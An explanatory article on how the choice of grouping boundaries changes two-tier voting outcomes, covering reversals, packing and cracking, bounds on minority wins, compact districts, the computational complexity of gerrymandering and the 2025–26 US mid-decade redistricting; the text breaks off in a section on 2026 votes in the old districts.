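# How the Choice of Grouping Boundaries Changes the Outcome of Two-Tier Aggregation

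## What is two-tier aggregation, and how can boundaries change its result?

Two-tier aggregation is a way of reaching a collective decision by first settling a result within each of several groups and then combining those results into one. In British and Canadian general elections, voters in each constituency choose a member of parliament, and the members then determine who governs. American presidential elections also have two tiers, with states as the groups, as does a council of countries in which each government votes on behalf of its citizens. The groups can also be clusters of survey respondents rather than places, as may happen when developers use public opinion to set an AI system's values.

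Each group is a *unit*. A division of everyone into units, with each person in exactly one, is a *partition*. The *pooled total* is the count over all individuals regardless of unit, as in a referendum. Usually the two-tier result and the pooled total favour the same option. When the option with the pooled majority loses the two-tier vote, the result is a *reversal*. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences, a reversal is also called a "referendum paradox" or "compound majority paradox" (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, 2002). *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) makes the same comparison between a council's vote and a hypothetical referendum of the whole population.

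Bervoets and Merlin (2011), in *Gerrymander-proof representative democracies*, write the procedure in a form that makes the role of the partition visible. Take n voters and m units. A function σ assigns each voter to one unit and leaves no unit empty. Each unit j has a rule f_j that turns the votes cast there into a single winner, and a final rule g turns the list of m winners into an overall winner. If π is the list of everyone's votes, the outcome is

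g( f_1(σ, π), …, f_m(σ, π) ).

An ordinary voting rule takes only π as input, but a two-tier rule also needs σ to determine a winner. Bervoets and Merlin point out that it is therefore not, strictly speaking, a social choice function.

### Nine voters in three units

Suppose nine people choose between A and B. Five prefer A and four prefer B, so A wins the pooled total. Now suppose the nine are divided into three units of three, the majority decides each unit, and the option that wins more units wins overall.

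If the units are AAA, ABB and ABB, A wins the first unanimously and B wins the other two by two votes to one, so B wins overall by two units to one, which is a reversal. If the units are AAA, AAB and BBB, A wins by two units to one. In both cases the voters have the same preferences, everyone votes, and every unit has three members and counts once. The only difference is that one A voter from the third unit has traded places with one B voter from the second.

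There are 280 ways to divide nine people into three units of three. They fall into three patterns.

| Units | Number of partitions | Units won (A–B) | Overall winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA, ABB, ABB | 60 | 1–2 | B |
| AAA, AAB, BBB | 40 | 2–1 | A |
| AAB, AAB, ABB | 180 | 2–1 | A |

If the partition were chosen at random, the pooled majority's choice would therefore win in 220 cases out of 280, or nearly four times in five. Someone who wants B to win has to choose the partition deliberately or get lucky. B also needs all four of its supporters, because it must win two units with at least two votes in each. With only three supporters, B could not win under any of the 280 partitions.

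Feix and colleagues give the general condition for three units of n voters each. Write n₁, n₂ and n₃ for the votes that one option receives in the three units. That option wins units 1 and 2, and loses the pooled total, when

n₁ > n/2, n₂ > n/2, and n₁ + n₂ + n₃ < 3n/2.

Five other cases are like it, because either option can benefit and the one that does can lose any of the three units. In the partition that elects B, B's count is 2 in each of the two units it wins and 0 in the third. With n = 3, each 2 is more than half of its unit (1.5), but the sum of 4 is less than half of the total (4.5).

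Two techniques, *packing* and *cracking*, produce this outcome. Packing concentrates one side's supporters in a few units that they win by far more than they need, and cracking spreads them over units where they fall short of a majority. The partition that elects B packs three A voters into one unit, where two would be enough to win, and cracks the other two by placing each in a unit with two B voters. The partition AAA, AAB, BBB packs three B voters into one unit and leaves the fourth outvoted in another. The techniques tend to occur together because the mapmaker must place every voter. Opponents who are not cracked have to go into units their side wins, and packing keeps those units few. A packed unit alone shows little about the overall result, since A has a surplus vote in AAA under both partitions but still wins under one of them.

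### The lost margins

Swapping two people can change the result because the first step discards information about the votes. In Bervoets and Merlin's set-up, g receives only the names of the unit winners, not the vote counts or margins of victory. AAA and AAB are both passed to g as "A", although A leads by three votes in the first and by one in the second.

A's lead in unit j is m_j, which is negative where B is ahead. The partition that elects B has leads of 3, −1 and −1, and the partition that elects A has leads of 3, 1 and −3. Both sets add up to 1, which is A's lead in the pooled total. Any other partition would give the same sum because it contains the same nine votes. Two-tier aggregation takes the sign of each lead before adding, so the first partition gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, a win for B, and the second gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a win for A. Boundaries can therefore change the two-tier result,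 sign(Σ sign(m_j)), but not the pooled result, sign(Σ m_j).

Boundaries can change the result because the first step records a lead of any size as one win. If each unit instead passed up its margin, and the second step added the margins, the choice of boundaries would not matter. Referendums are also counted in two steps, but they avoid this effect because officials count the votes in each locality and then add the figures.

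### Unit winners, unit shares and the overall winner

The statement that a new boundary "changed the result" is ambiguous. The boundary may have changed the winner in a particular unit, the share of units each side holds, or the overall winner. A unit's winner can change without changing either side's share of units or the overall winner.

If three units are made up of AAA, AAB and BBB, exchanging both A voters in the second unit for two B voters from the third turns the second into BBB and the third into AAB. This changes the winner in two units, which matters a lot to the candidates there, but A still wins two of the three units.

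A larger example shows that boundaries can change the winner's share of units or change who wins. Suppose fifteen people, nine for A and six for B, form five units of three. A wins by three units to two if the units are AAA, AAA, AAB, ABB, BBB, and by four to one if they are AAB, AAB, AAB, AAB, ABB. B wins by three to two if they are AAA, AAA, ABB, ABB, ABB. Winning four units instead of three may make no difference in a presidential election, but in a parliament it can give a party enough seats to amend the constitution.

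### Votes, turnout and weight

In all of these examples, people move between units but their votes stay fixed. Bervoets and Merlin explicitly assume this, and it distinguishes gerrymandering from the more familiar kind of manipulation, in which voters misreport what they want. The assumption is an idealisation, because a voter placed in a different district may face different candidates and choose differently. It therefore suits a vote on one common question better than a contest among local politicians.

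Turnout and the weight of units can also affect the result, separately from boundaries. *An Integrated Perspective on the Three Potential Sources of Partisan Bias* (Grofman, Koetzle and Brunell, 1997) identifies three possible reasons why some parties can win a given share of seats with fewer votes than others need: unequal unit sizes (malapportionment), differences in turnout, and the geographic distribution of each party's vote. Redrawing units of equal size acts on the third. Turnout can have an effect even when boundaries stay the same, because a unit where only a third of the people vote still counts for a whole seat, so a party that is strong in such units needs fewer votes per seat.

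The weight of a vote can change when boundaries are left alone, as well as when they are deliberately redrawn. When the US Supreme Court decided *Baker v. Carr* in 1962, rural congressional districts in many states had far fewer people than urban ones, which gave rural votes more weight. In *The Partisan Consequences of Baker v. Carr*, Brunell and Grofman attribute this partly to states that had repeatedly failed to redraw their districts as the cities grew.

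Bervoets and Merlin use an example with five voters, three for a and two for b. If the three a voters share a unit and each b voter has a unit alone, b wins by two units to one. If one b voter instead joins two of the a voters, and the third a voter has a unit alone, a wins. But b's win is partly due to unequal unit sizes, since a unit of one voter counts as much as a unit of three. An example with nine voters in equal units removes this effect, so any change in the result when the same votes are regrouped is due to the grouping alone.

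A French case shows weight deciding the matter without any redrawing. Feix and colleagues tabulate the 2001 local elections in Caen and seventeen neighbouring towns, which send representatives to a joint council. The left received 54.3 percent of the votes and won most of the towns, and it got 26 of the 70 council seats. The city of Caen alone had 26 seats, and all of them went to the right. At one vote per town the left would have controlled the council. (The 54.3 percent probably flatters the left, since the table has no votes at all for the right in eight of the towns.)

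Reversals also occur where nobody is known to have arranged them. Feix and colleagues list the British election of 1951 and the American election of 2000. In 1951, Labour won 48.7 percent of the vote and 295 seats, while the Conservatives won 48.0 percent and 321 seats. In 2000, Al Gore won 48.4 percent of the vote but lost to George W. Bush, who won 47.9 percent. No one had drawn the state lines with that contest in mind. Smaller parties kept all of these shares below half, so these are reversals in the looser sense that the side with the most votes lost.

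Even when a map has been redrawn, it can be hard to tell from the election returns how much the new boundaries changed the result. According to *Stacking the States, Stacking the House*, Democrats won 14 of Ohio's 21 congressional seats under a new map in 1890, although Republicans outpolled them by 49 percent to 47.5. Democrats had held 5 seats before that election. The nine-seat gain can't simply be credited to the map, because Ohioans also cast new votes that year. Isolating the map's effect would require counting the 1890 ballots again in the old districts.

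### The original gerrymander

The word "gerrymander", for drawing boundaries to favour one side, comes from Massachusetts. On 11 February 1812 Governor Elbridge Gerry signed a law that redrew the state senate districts to the advantage of his own party, the Jeffersonian Republicans (no relation to the modern party). Republican legislators had concentrated the Federalist vote in a few districts and spread their own over many. By the figures in Mass Moments' *"Gerrymander" Born in Massachusetts*, 50,164 Republican votes then won 29 seats and 51,766 Federalist votes won 11. Massachusetts Historical Society's *The Gerry-Mander* gives the Federalists a third of the seats, slightly more than that count, but agrees that they won the popular vote. The best-known district was Essex South, a long, curving string of towns that chose three senators. The third winner there received 2,935 votes, four more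 than the 2,931 needed for a majority, according to the returns in Tufts University's *Massachusetts 1812 State Senate, Essex County*. An artist added wings and claws to the outline of the district, somebody compared it to a salamander, and on 26 March the *Boston Gazette* printed the name "Gerry-mander". This was the word's first appearance, according to the geographer Kenneth Martis in *Gerrymandering*. Accounts differ on who thought of it. Gerry may deserve little of the blame for the law, since the Massachusetts Historical Society finds little evidence that he wrote it or strongly supported it. He lost the governorship that spring in a statewide vote that was not divided into districts.

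### Choosing the partition

Voters, as well as legislatures, can alter a partition. Bervoets and Merlin mention American students, who may vote either in their home state or in the state where they study, and supporters of Ralph Nader, who proposed in 2000 that voters in different states exchange votes. Formally, both are the same as moving a boundary, because the votes stay the same and their location changes. But a student who picks a state moves only one vote, while whoever draws the map sets the partition σ for everyone at once and can do so without persuading anyone or casting a ballot.

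## How far can redrawing the units move the outcome?

In the nine-voter example, B won with four votes, or 44 percent. With more voters and more units, a smaller minority can win, down to a limit of one quarter of the vote. That limit assumes the mapmaker knows how everyone will vote and can put any voter in any unit. In practice, the mapmaker has to work with where voters live, which restricts the result greatly in some places and hardly at all in others.

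### The smallest winning minority

Take k units of m voters each, with k and m both odd so that there are no ties. An option wins overall if it wins (k + 1)/2 units, and it wins a unit if it gets (m + 1)/2 votes there. Votes in the remaining units do nothing for it, so the smallest number of votes that can win is

(k + 1)/2 × (m + 1)/2.

As a share of all km voters, this is ¼ × (1 + 1/k) × (1 + 1/m). For three units of three voters the share is 4/9, as in the example. As k and m grow, both brackets approach 1 and the share approaches a quarter, because the option needs just over half the votes in just over half the units. The other side can then lose with almost three quarters of the vote. Miller derives the same expression in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College* (2011). He calls the limit the "25%–75% rule" and finds it in work by Schattschneider (1942) and May (1948).

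The limit of a quarter applies when there are two options. If there are three and the option with the most votes wins each unit, just over a third of a unit's votes can be enough to win it, and the limit falls to a sixth.

For a fixed number of voters, the minimum depends on how many units there are. With 81 voters it comes out as follows.

| Arrangement of 81 voters | Fewest votes that can win | Share of all votes |
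| --- | --- | --- |
| One pool | 41 | 50.6% |
| 3 units of 27 | 2 × 14 = 28 | 34.6% |
| 9 units of 9 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 30.9% |
| 27 units of 3 | 14 × 2 = 28 | 34.6% |
| 3 regions, each of 3 units of 9 | 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 | 24.7% |

Nine units of nine require the fewest votes to win of any two-tier arrangement. The formula expands to (km + k + m + 1)/4, and when km is fixed, k + m is smallest when k and m are equal. Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, prove a similar result about probabilities. In their model, one option is correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it. A direct vote is then more likely to produce the correct result than a two-tier vote, and for large electorates the difference is greatest when the number of groups equals the size of each group.

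A third tier lowers the minimum again. In the last row of the table, an option needs two of the three regions, two of the three units in each, and five of the nine voters in each of those units. Each tier multiplies the required share by a little over one half, so the limit for three tiers is an eighth. One of Böttcher and Kernell's examples has 729 voters in nine groups, each made up of nine groups of nine, so an option could win with 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 votes, or 17 percent.

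When nobody has drawn the boundaries for that purpose, elections rarely come near these limits. Miller took each two-candidate presidential election since 1828, shifted the vote by the same amount in every state, and measured how far above half the national vote a candidate could be and still lose. The average was about three quarters of a percentage point. He excluded from that average a hypothetical version of the 1860 election in which Abraham Lincoln still wins even though all his opponents unite behind a single candidate. Lincoln carries most of the northern states with no more than about 60 percent in any of them, while his opponents win nearly all the votes in the slave states. This pattern is close to the most extreme the formula allows, and it arose from the sectional conflict that soon led to the Civil War.

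### How many units a share of the vote can win

In a parliament, the number of units a side wins matters even if it does not win most of them. Suppose a side has a share b of all votes, with b below one half, and there are k equal units. Each unit contains 1/k of the voters, so winning one costs just over 1/(2k) of the total vote. If the side wins w units and spends nothing on the others, then

w × 1/(2k) < b, or w < 2bk.

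A side with a share b of the vote can therefore win up to about 2b of the units. With ten units, each win takes slightly more than 5 percent of all votes. Eight wins take slightly more than 40 percent, so a side with 41 percent can win eight of the ten. Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker (2021) give this example and the general result in *Political Districting without Geography*. A side with exactly 40 percent can win only seven, because trying for an eighth would leave at least one unit tied.

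They also point out that a minority with more than a quarter of the vote, such as 26 percent, can control a legislature. At 26 percent, the legislature has to be fairly large. That share can win 52 seats in a chamber of 101, but only five in a chamber of ten, where winning six requires more than 30 percent.

The same side can also win no units. A mapmaker who works for the majority can give every unit the same mix of voters as the whole electorate, so that a side with 41 percent loses each one 41 to 59. That side can therefore win anywhere from zero to eight units, depending on the map. The range is widest when the two sides are nearly level. A side with 10 percent of the vote can win at most one unit in ten, but a side with 49 percent can win anywhere from zero to nine.

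Packing can have a large effect without being extreme. In another of Benadè and colleagues' examples, a party with 40 percent of the vote wins six of ten seats. This is possible if its opponents win the other four with an average of only slightly more than 75 percent of the vote, which would not look unusual in a big city or a rural stronghold.

The ceiling assumes wins by the narrowest possible margin. A side that spreads 41 percent of the total vote over eight of ten equal units has 51.25 percent in each, and it could lose all eight after a small shift in opinion. If it aims for only seven, it can have 58.6 percent in each.

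### Fifty voters in five districts

Tapp (2018), in *Measuring Political Gerrymandering*, uses a state small enough to count by hand. It has 50 voters, 30 for the red party and 20 for the blue, and five districts of ten. He compares three plans. One is proportional and gives red three seats and blue two. Another gives red all five, which is possible only if red wins every district by six votes to four, since five bare majorities use up exactly 30 votes. The third gives blue three seats. Its districts can look like this:

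| District | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue votes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Red votes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Winner | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red | Red | Blue, 3–2 |

Blue wins three districts by bare majorities, using 18 of its 20 votes. The other two could go in any district without changing the result. The plan packs 18 red voters into districts 4 and 5 and cracks the other 12 across districts 1 to 3. Blue cannot win four districts, because that would take 24 votes.

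Small units make the mapmaker's task somewhat harder, because a bare majority of ten voters is six, or 60 percent. Blue would need 48 percent of the vote to win four districts here. In a state of 5,000 voters with five districts of 1,000, it would need 2,004 votes, or just over 40 percent, to win four.

Benadè and colleagues derive an identity that fits any plan with equal units. Let r be red's share of the whole vote, R its average share in the districts it wins, and B blue's average share in the districts blue wins. Then

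red's share of the districts = (r + B − 1) / (R + B − 1).

Under the blue plan this is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.4, or two districts of five. The overall vote fixes r, so the mapmaker can change the result only through the two averages, R and B. Raising R packs red's supporters, and lowering B towards one half spreads blue's supporters over more districts and cracks red's. The number of seats doesn't depend on how the votes vary among the districts one party wins, as long as the average stays the same.

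Actual maps usually stay well below the ceiling. Tapp cites Pennsylvania in 2012, where Republicans won 13 of the 18 congressional seats with about 49 percent of the vote. They could have won up to 17 under the formula.

### Units of unequal size

All of these limits depend on the units having equal numbers of voters. Without that requirement, and with one vote per unit, a winning side needs no minimum share of the voters. Suppose a million voters are divided into three units, with one voter in each of the first two and the other 999,998 in the third. If the two lone voters agree, they win by two units to one, whatever everyone else wants. With k units, (k + 1)/2 voters can do the same. This is an extreme version of Bervoets and Merlin's five-voter example.

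If each unit has a weight equal to its number of voters, the two lone voters lose, because their combined weight is 2 against 999,998. The quarter bound still holds, whatever the sizes of the units. Let N be the number of voters, and let W be the number who live in units that the winner carries. The winner needs more than half of the total weight, so W is greater than N/2. It also has more than half of the votes in each unit it carries, so it has more than W/2 votes, which is more than N/4. An option with a quarter of the vote or less therefore always loses, but the bound does not guarantee that an option with 70 percent wins.

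When units are weighted by population, one large unit can also decide the outcome alone. Among 101 voters, a unit of 51 outweighs all the others combined, so 26 votes in that unit are enough to win.

Electoral votes in the American Electoral College are not proportional to population, because every state gets at least three. Miller ranked the states by how much the allocation favours them and found that the most favoured ones can form an electoral majority while casting about 45 percent of the popular vote. A candidate who won just over half the vote in those states and none elsewhere would become president with slightly under 23 percent of the national vote. The small states' advantage therefore lowers the theoretical minimum by only two or three percentage points.

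Better weights would not have prevented many past reversals either. Miller recalculated past elections with each state's weight exactly proportional to the votes cast there. This corrects two of the three reversals he counts, those of 1876 and 2000, but in 1888 Grover Cleveland still loses with more votes than his opponent. It also creates a new reversal in 1916, because Woodrow Wilson, who won both the popular vote and the presidency, now loses the presidency.

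### Compact districts

Mapmakers for a legislature cannot assign voters to districts freely. According to Benadè and colleagues, 34 American states require districts to be contiguous (in one piece) and 31 require them to be compact. Compactness has several definitions. The Polsby–Popper score compares a district's area with the square of its perimeter, so a long, winding boundary scores badly. A stricter condition is convexity, which requires a straight line between any two points in the district to stay inside it.

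Requiring districts to be convex does nothing to stop a majority from taking every seat, as Soberón explains in *Gerrymandering, Sandwiches, and Topology*. He starts from the two-dimensional ham sandwich theorem, by which a single straight line can divide both the red voters and the blue voters exactly in half. To see why, we can draw two parallel lines, one halving the red voters and one halving the blue, and rotate them together, adjusting each so that it keeps halving its own colour. After half a turn, both lines are back where they started but point the other way. If the blue line started to the left of the red line, it is now to the right, so at some moment the two coincided.

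That line produces two districts with the same mix of voters as the whole state. Cutting each part repeatedly in the same way gives four districts, then eight. Bespamyatnikh, Kirkpatrick and Snoeyink in 2000 and Sakai in 2002 extended the result to any number of districts, provided that each colour divides evenly among them and no three voters stand on one line. So wherever people live, there is a map of equal districts, convex except for any dents in the state's own border, in which the majority wins every district.

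The theorem gives a minority party no such promise, because its reach depends on where its supporters live. Alexeev and Mixon (2017), in *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts*, study a favourable case. They place an even number of voters around the edge of a circular state and let each one choose a party by tossing a fair coin. The mapmaker sees the votes and then divides the state into two equal districts with a straight cut. They prove that half-disks are the best possible shapes on three measures of compactness at once. Even so, in a large electorate the mapmaker's party wins an average of

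3/4 − 1/(2(1 + e^π)) ≈ 73%

of the districts. It wins both about half of the time, essentially whenever it has more votes, and it wins neither only about 4 percent of the time. So when it is behind in the overall vote, it still gets one of the two districts in more than nine cases out of ten.

They also tried the method on Wisconsin, using the 2016 presidential vote to represent party support. Donald Trump received 1,405,284 votes there and Hillary Clinton 1,382,536. By repeatedly using straight lines to split regions into two nearly equal populations, they drew one map in which Republicans won all eight districts and another in which Democrats won seven. By the formula for equal units, seven is the most that any partition could have given the Democrats, so the straight-line rule did not lower either party's maximum here.

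A nearly tied state is easy to gerrymander, but a group that is clearly outnumbered and evenly mixed with everyone else can almost never form the majority in a large, compact district. Alexeev and Mixon (2024) prove in *Compact majority-minority districts almost never exist* that, for a uniformly distributed population, any district that contains a fixed fraction of the people and in which the minority group forms the majority almost certainly has a tiny Polsby–Popper score. A large district with a simple outline contains roughly the same mix as the whole state, so the boundary has to wind around people's homes to collect enough of the minority. Because a contorted district may be the only way to give a scattered minority a seat, its shape is weak evidence of bad intent, just as the tidy shapes in the Wisconsin maps are weak evidence of good intent.

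Massachusetts shows how much an even mixture can matter. Benadè and colleagues put the Republican share there at roughly 30 percent, and with nine congressional seats the formula would let Republicans win as many as five. But mapmakers build districts out of towns and precincts, and a party can win a district only if enough of these favor it. Duchin (2019), in *Locating the Representational Baseline*, examined 13 statewide elections in Massachusetts. In five of them, no collection of towns or precincts with the population of a congressional district had a Republican majority, even if the pieces did not have to touch, so relaxing the rules on shape would not have helped. There were enough Republican voters, but they made up about the same proportion of nearly every town and precinct.

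The factor of two in the formula is therefore a limit for a mapmaker who sorts individuals. A mapmaker who sorts whole neighbourhoods can approach that limit only if the neighbourhoods differ politically, and can get closer to it the more they differ.

### Finding the best partition

Finding the most favourable partition is easy when there are two options, equal units and no geographic constraints. Voters on the same side are interchangeable, so only the two totals matter. The mapmaker puts a bare majority of supporters into one unit, then into another, and continues until too few remain for one more win. Opponents and leftover supporters fill the empty places. Every win requires at least a bare majority, so no other partition can win more units. In Tapp's state, dividing 20 supporters into bare majorities of 6 gives three wins, with two supporters left over.

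Finding a redrawing that changes the winner becomes computationally hard when districts must be connected. *Gerrymandering: A Briber's Perspective* (Dey, 2020) considers a mapmaker who starts from an existing partition and wants to make a favourite option win by moving no more than a given number of voters. If any group of voters can form a district, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time for any fixed number of options, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. If districts must be connected, the problem is NP-complete even with two options and two districts. No known polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Dey mentions elections inside organisations and on online platforms as cases where there is no reason to require connected districts.

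Removing geographic constraints is not always enough to make the problem easy. *Gerrymandering on graphs* (2021) cites a proof that the problem is NP-complete with two districts and two candidates even when every piece of the map borders every other. This is because the pieces can be blocks of votes of different sizes, which the mapmaker must not split. Suppose your side has two blocks of ten votes, and the opposing blocks add up to 18. You can win both districts only if the opposing blocks divide into two groups of exactly nine, and with many blocks of uneven sizes, it can take a very long search to find out whether they do. Dey finds a similar obstacle when some voters are harder to move than others. The problem is easy when the mapmaker can place voters one at a time and all of them are equally easy to move.

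For actual maps, Dippel, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2023), in *Gerrymandering Planar Graphs*, treat each county as a point linked to its neighbours. They prove that finding the best partition of such a map is NP-complete even with two candidates. With many candidates, it is hard even to tell whether the mapmaker can win a single district. They also give a polynomial-time method for maps with few layers, which they consider typical in practice. The first layer is the outermost ring of counties, the second is the outermost ring once those are removed, and so on. The method requires a fixed number of candidates and vote counts that are not enormous. When the links between counties form a tree, Bentert, Koana and Niedermeier (2021) show in *The Complexity of Gerrymandering Over Graphs* that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for two parties but is hard for three.

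Even when a fixed rule assigns voters to districts, such as requiring everyone to vote at the nearest ballot box, a mapmaker can influence the outcome by choosing where to put the boxes. Eiben, Fomin and colleagues (2020) show in *Manipulating Districts to Win Elections* that choosing the best sites is NP-complete even with two candidates. They also point out that when there are few districts, a computer can try every combination of sites. With 20 possible sites and three boxes, there are only 1,140 combinations.

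NP-completeness concerns the worst cases and the exact optimum, whereas a mapmaker has one particular state to divide and will usually accept a map that is good enough. Dey therefore seems too hopeful in concluding from his results that district elections are "quite resistant" to this kind of manipulation, as do Eiben and colleagues in calling the hardness of their problem good news. Dippel and colleagues show that for a fixed number of candidates, and counties with one vote each, a fast method can guarantee a constant fraction of the greatest possible number of wins, as long as that number is large enough. In Wisconsin, straight cuts were enough to reach the maximum for both parties.

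## What happens to a planned advantage when opinions shift?

A side that wins eight of ten equal units with 41 percent of the vote loses all eight if its share falls by 1.3 points in every unit. It can make its wins safer by concentrating the same supporters in fewer units. With seven units, it has 58.6 percent in each and can survive a swing of 8.5 points. With six, which is still a majority, it has 68.3 percent in each and can survive a swing of 18 points.

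The eight units have the same thin margin, so they all change hands at the same time. Political scientists use the term "dummymander" for a map that loses seats for the side that drew it.

### How wide should the margins be?

Owen and Grofman (1988), in *Optimal partisan gerrymandering*, work out how many districts a party should try to win when it can't predict the next election. They give each district j a number α_j, between −1 and 1, for how strongly its voters favour the party. The swing against the party is a random number Z, the same in every district, and the party wins each district where α_j is greater than Z. Redrawing boundaries doesn't change the voters, so the mapmaker can raise α_j in one district only by lowering it in others. If H(x) is the probability that Z is below x, the party's expected number of seats is Σ H(α_j).

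For evenly matched parties, the best plan usually has only two kinds of district. The party concedes some overwhelmingly, at −1, and gives all the others the same positive level x*, which solves

H(x*) − (x* + 1) h(x*) = H(−1),

where h is the slope of H. The stronger districts make up a fraction 1/(1 + x*) of the total. They should be equally strong because small tides are more common than large ones. Moving some support from a very safe district to a weaker one therefore helps the second more than it hurts the first. A higher x* would make all of these districts safer, but the party would have to concede more seats to pay for it, and at the solution the two effects balance.

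In Owen and Grofman's example, Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ½. The party should then take a solid lead in 70 percent of the districts and concede the other 30 percent. It usually wins 70 percent of the seats, but with probability 0.20 it wins none. On average, it wins 56.6 percent of the seats.

A party that cares more about controlling the legislature should concede more districts. If control requires 52 percent of the seats, the best plan strengthens exactly 52 percent of the districts and gives up the rest. The party's average falls to about 51 percent of the seats, but its chance of losing every seat falls to 3 percent. The party must therefore choose between an 80 percent chance of control, usually with a large majority, and a 97 percent chance, usually with a small one.

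A cautious partisan map can look like a deal to protect the incumbents of both parties, because both win most of their seats comfortably. Owen and Grofman's example is the California congressional plan that Democrats drew in 1981 under Congressman Philip Burton. In 1982 the Democratic winners averaged 64.0 percent of the vote and the Republican winners 66.1 percent, and only six of the 45 winners got less than 55 percent. Owen and Grofman estimated that Republicans would need a shift of about 20 points to end the Democrats' majority of the state's seats.

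The risk of losing every lead at once comes from assuming that opinion shifts equally in all districts. If districts swung independently, a party with many modest leads would lose some and keep others. It could then do better by strengthening more districts than it needs for a majority, so that it could lose a few and still win.

### Which voters belong together?

In Owen and Grofman's model, the mapmaker sets the strength of each district directly. In Friedman and Holden's *Optimal Gerrymandering* (2008), the mapmaker instead places individual voters, who range from staunch supporters to staunch opponents, and has only imperfect information about where each one stands. Friedman and Holden prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the party should never follow the usual advice to spread its supporters evenly over the districts it hopes to win. It should instead put its staunchest supporters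 in the same districts as its staunchest opponents, with the supporters slightly outnumbering the opponents. This plan is known as "matching slices".

To see why this can work, suppose that people change sides only when national opinion shifts far enough, and that staunch voters need a larger shift than lukewarm ones. A district with 55 percent staunch supporters and 45 percent staunch opponents is then safe in almost any year, but a district with 55 percent lukewarm supporters is not. Staunch opponents in the first district do the party no more damage than lukewarm ones would, because each has one vote. The party can therefore group its staunchest opponents with a slightly larger number of its staunchest supporters, and keep the moderates, who may still come over, for the other districts.

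The argument is weaker if individual votes are hard to predict even when the national mood is known. Suppose staunch opponents vote for the party one time in ten and lukewarm ones four times in ten. On average, the party then gets ten votes from a hundred staunch opponents and 40 from a hundred lukewarm ones. Staunch opponents now hurt the party's chances in a district much more than lukewarm ones do, so the party should pack them into districts it doesn't aim to win.

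Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2023) combine both kinds of uncertainty in one model in *The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering*. When shared swings dominate, the best plan packs moderates and pairs the extremes, as in matching slices. When individual unpredictability dominates, it packs opponents and pairs more favourable voters, which is close to the traditional method. They estimate from precinct returns in recent US House elections that individual unpredictability dominates in practice and that traditional packing and cracking is approximately optimal.

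How freely the mapmaker can redraw districts also matters. *Partisan and bipartisan gerrymandering* interprets Owen and Grofman's plan as suited to a mapmaker with limited room to redraw, and contrasts it with the finer control that Friedman and Holden expect from modern computing. To match slices, a mapmaker must find staunch supporters and staunch opponents and put them in the same district, which is harder when they live far apart.

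Kolotilin and Wolitzky's estimate is about which voters to group together. A narrow lead can still be lost, and even a plan that wins the most seats on average can do very badly in a particular year.

### The American maps of 2025 and 2026

American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, President Donald Trump urged Republican states to redraw theirs early to protect the party's House majority in the November 2026 midterms. California's Democrats responded with their own new map. According to WTOP News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), Republicans hoped to gain as many as 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats hoped for six from two states. Ohio's constitution required the state to draw a new map, and a judge imposed Utah's.

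The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* lists the targeted districts, including three that were still undecided: Florida's 9th, Louisiana's 6th and North Carolina's 1st. Democrats later held the North Carolina seat.

| State | Party favoured | Seats it hoped to gain | Targeted seats it won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | Republican | 5 | 1 |
| Florida | Republican | 4 | 1 at most |
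| Ohio | Republican | 2 | 0 |
| Alabama | Republican | 1 | 0 |
| North Carolina | Republican | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | Republican | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | Republican | 1 | Runoff in December |
| Missouri | Republican | 1 | Courts blocked the map |
| California | Democratic | 5 | 5 |
| Utah | Democratic | 1 | 1 |

Nationally, Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats, their highest total since 2008, as Rakich (2026) notes in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*

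The Republican maps relied heavily on how people had voted for president in 2024. *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Trump had won all ten of the targeted districts in Texas, Florida and Alabama by at least nine points. He had also won 11 of the 14 new districts in North Carolina and 12 of the 15 in Ohio. The vote then moved by more than nine points, a lead that would be comfortable in many years. *Democrats' N.C. gains may last beyond 2026* (WFAE, 2026) compares the 2026 Senate races with the 2024 vote and finds shifts towards the Democrats of 22.2 points in North Carolina, 21.7 in Texas, 17.2 in Ohio and 10.1 in Florida. These figures are changes in the lead, which are twice the change in a party's share when voters switch sides.

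The Texas mapmakers were also counting on Hispanic voters who had recently moved towards Trump. Jewish Insider's *Redistricting won’t help Republicans as they once expected* (2025) warned a year before the election that two of the targeted seats lay along the Mexican border, in areas that had long voted Democratic before 2024. Both Democratic incumbents won easily, Henry Cuellar by more than 62,000 votes and Vicente Gonzalez by more than 32,000, according to CBS News' *Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires*. Hunt attributes most of the seats that Democrats kept in Texas and Florida to Hispanic voters who had supported Trump. Even in Tennessee's 9th district, which Trump had won by 21 points, the Republican candidate won by only about one point.

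In California and Utah, the swing helped the party that the new lines favoured. A California district drawn with a small Democratic lead became safer in 2026, while a Texas district drawn with a small Republican lead became a Democratic seat. The contrast between California and Texas is therefore poor evidence that California's mapmakers were more skilful.

### The 2026 votes in the old districts

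Counting seats before and after an election mixes the effect of new district lines with the effect of new votes, as in Ohio in 1890. In *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, Trende (2026) tries to separate the two effects. For each state, he compares the lead in every district in 2026 with the presidential lead there in 2024, takes the median change, and applies it to the old districts.

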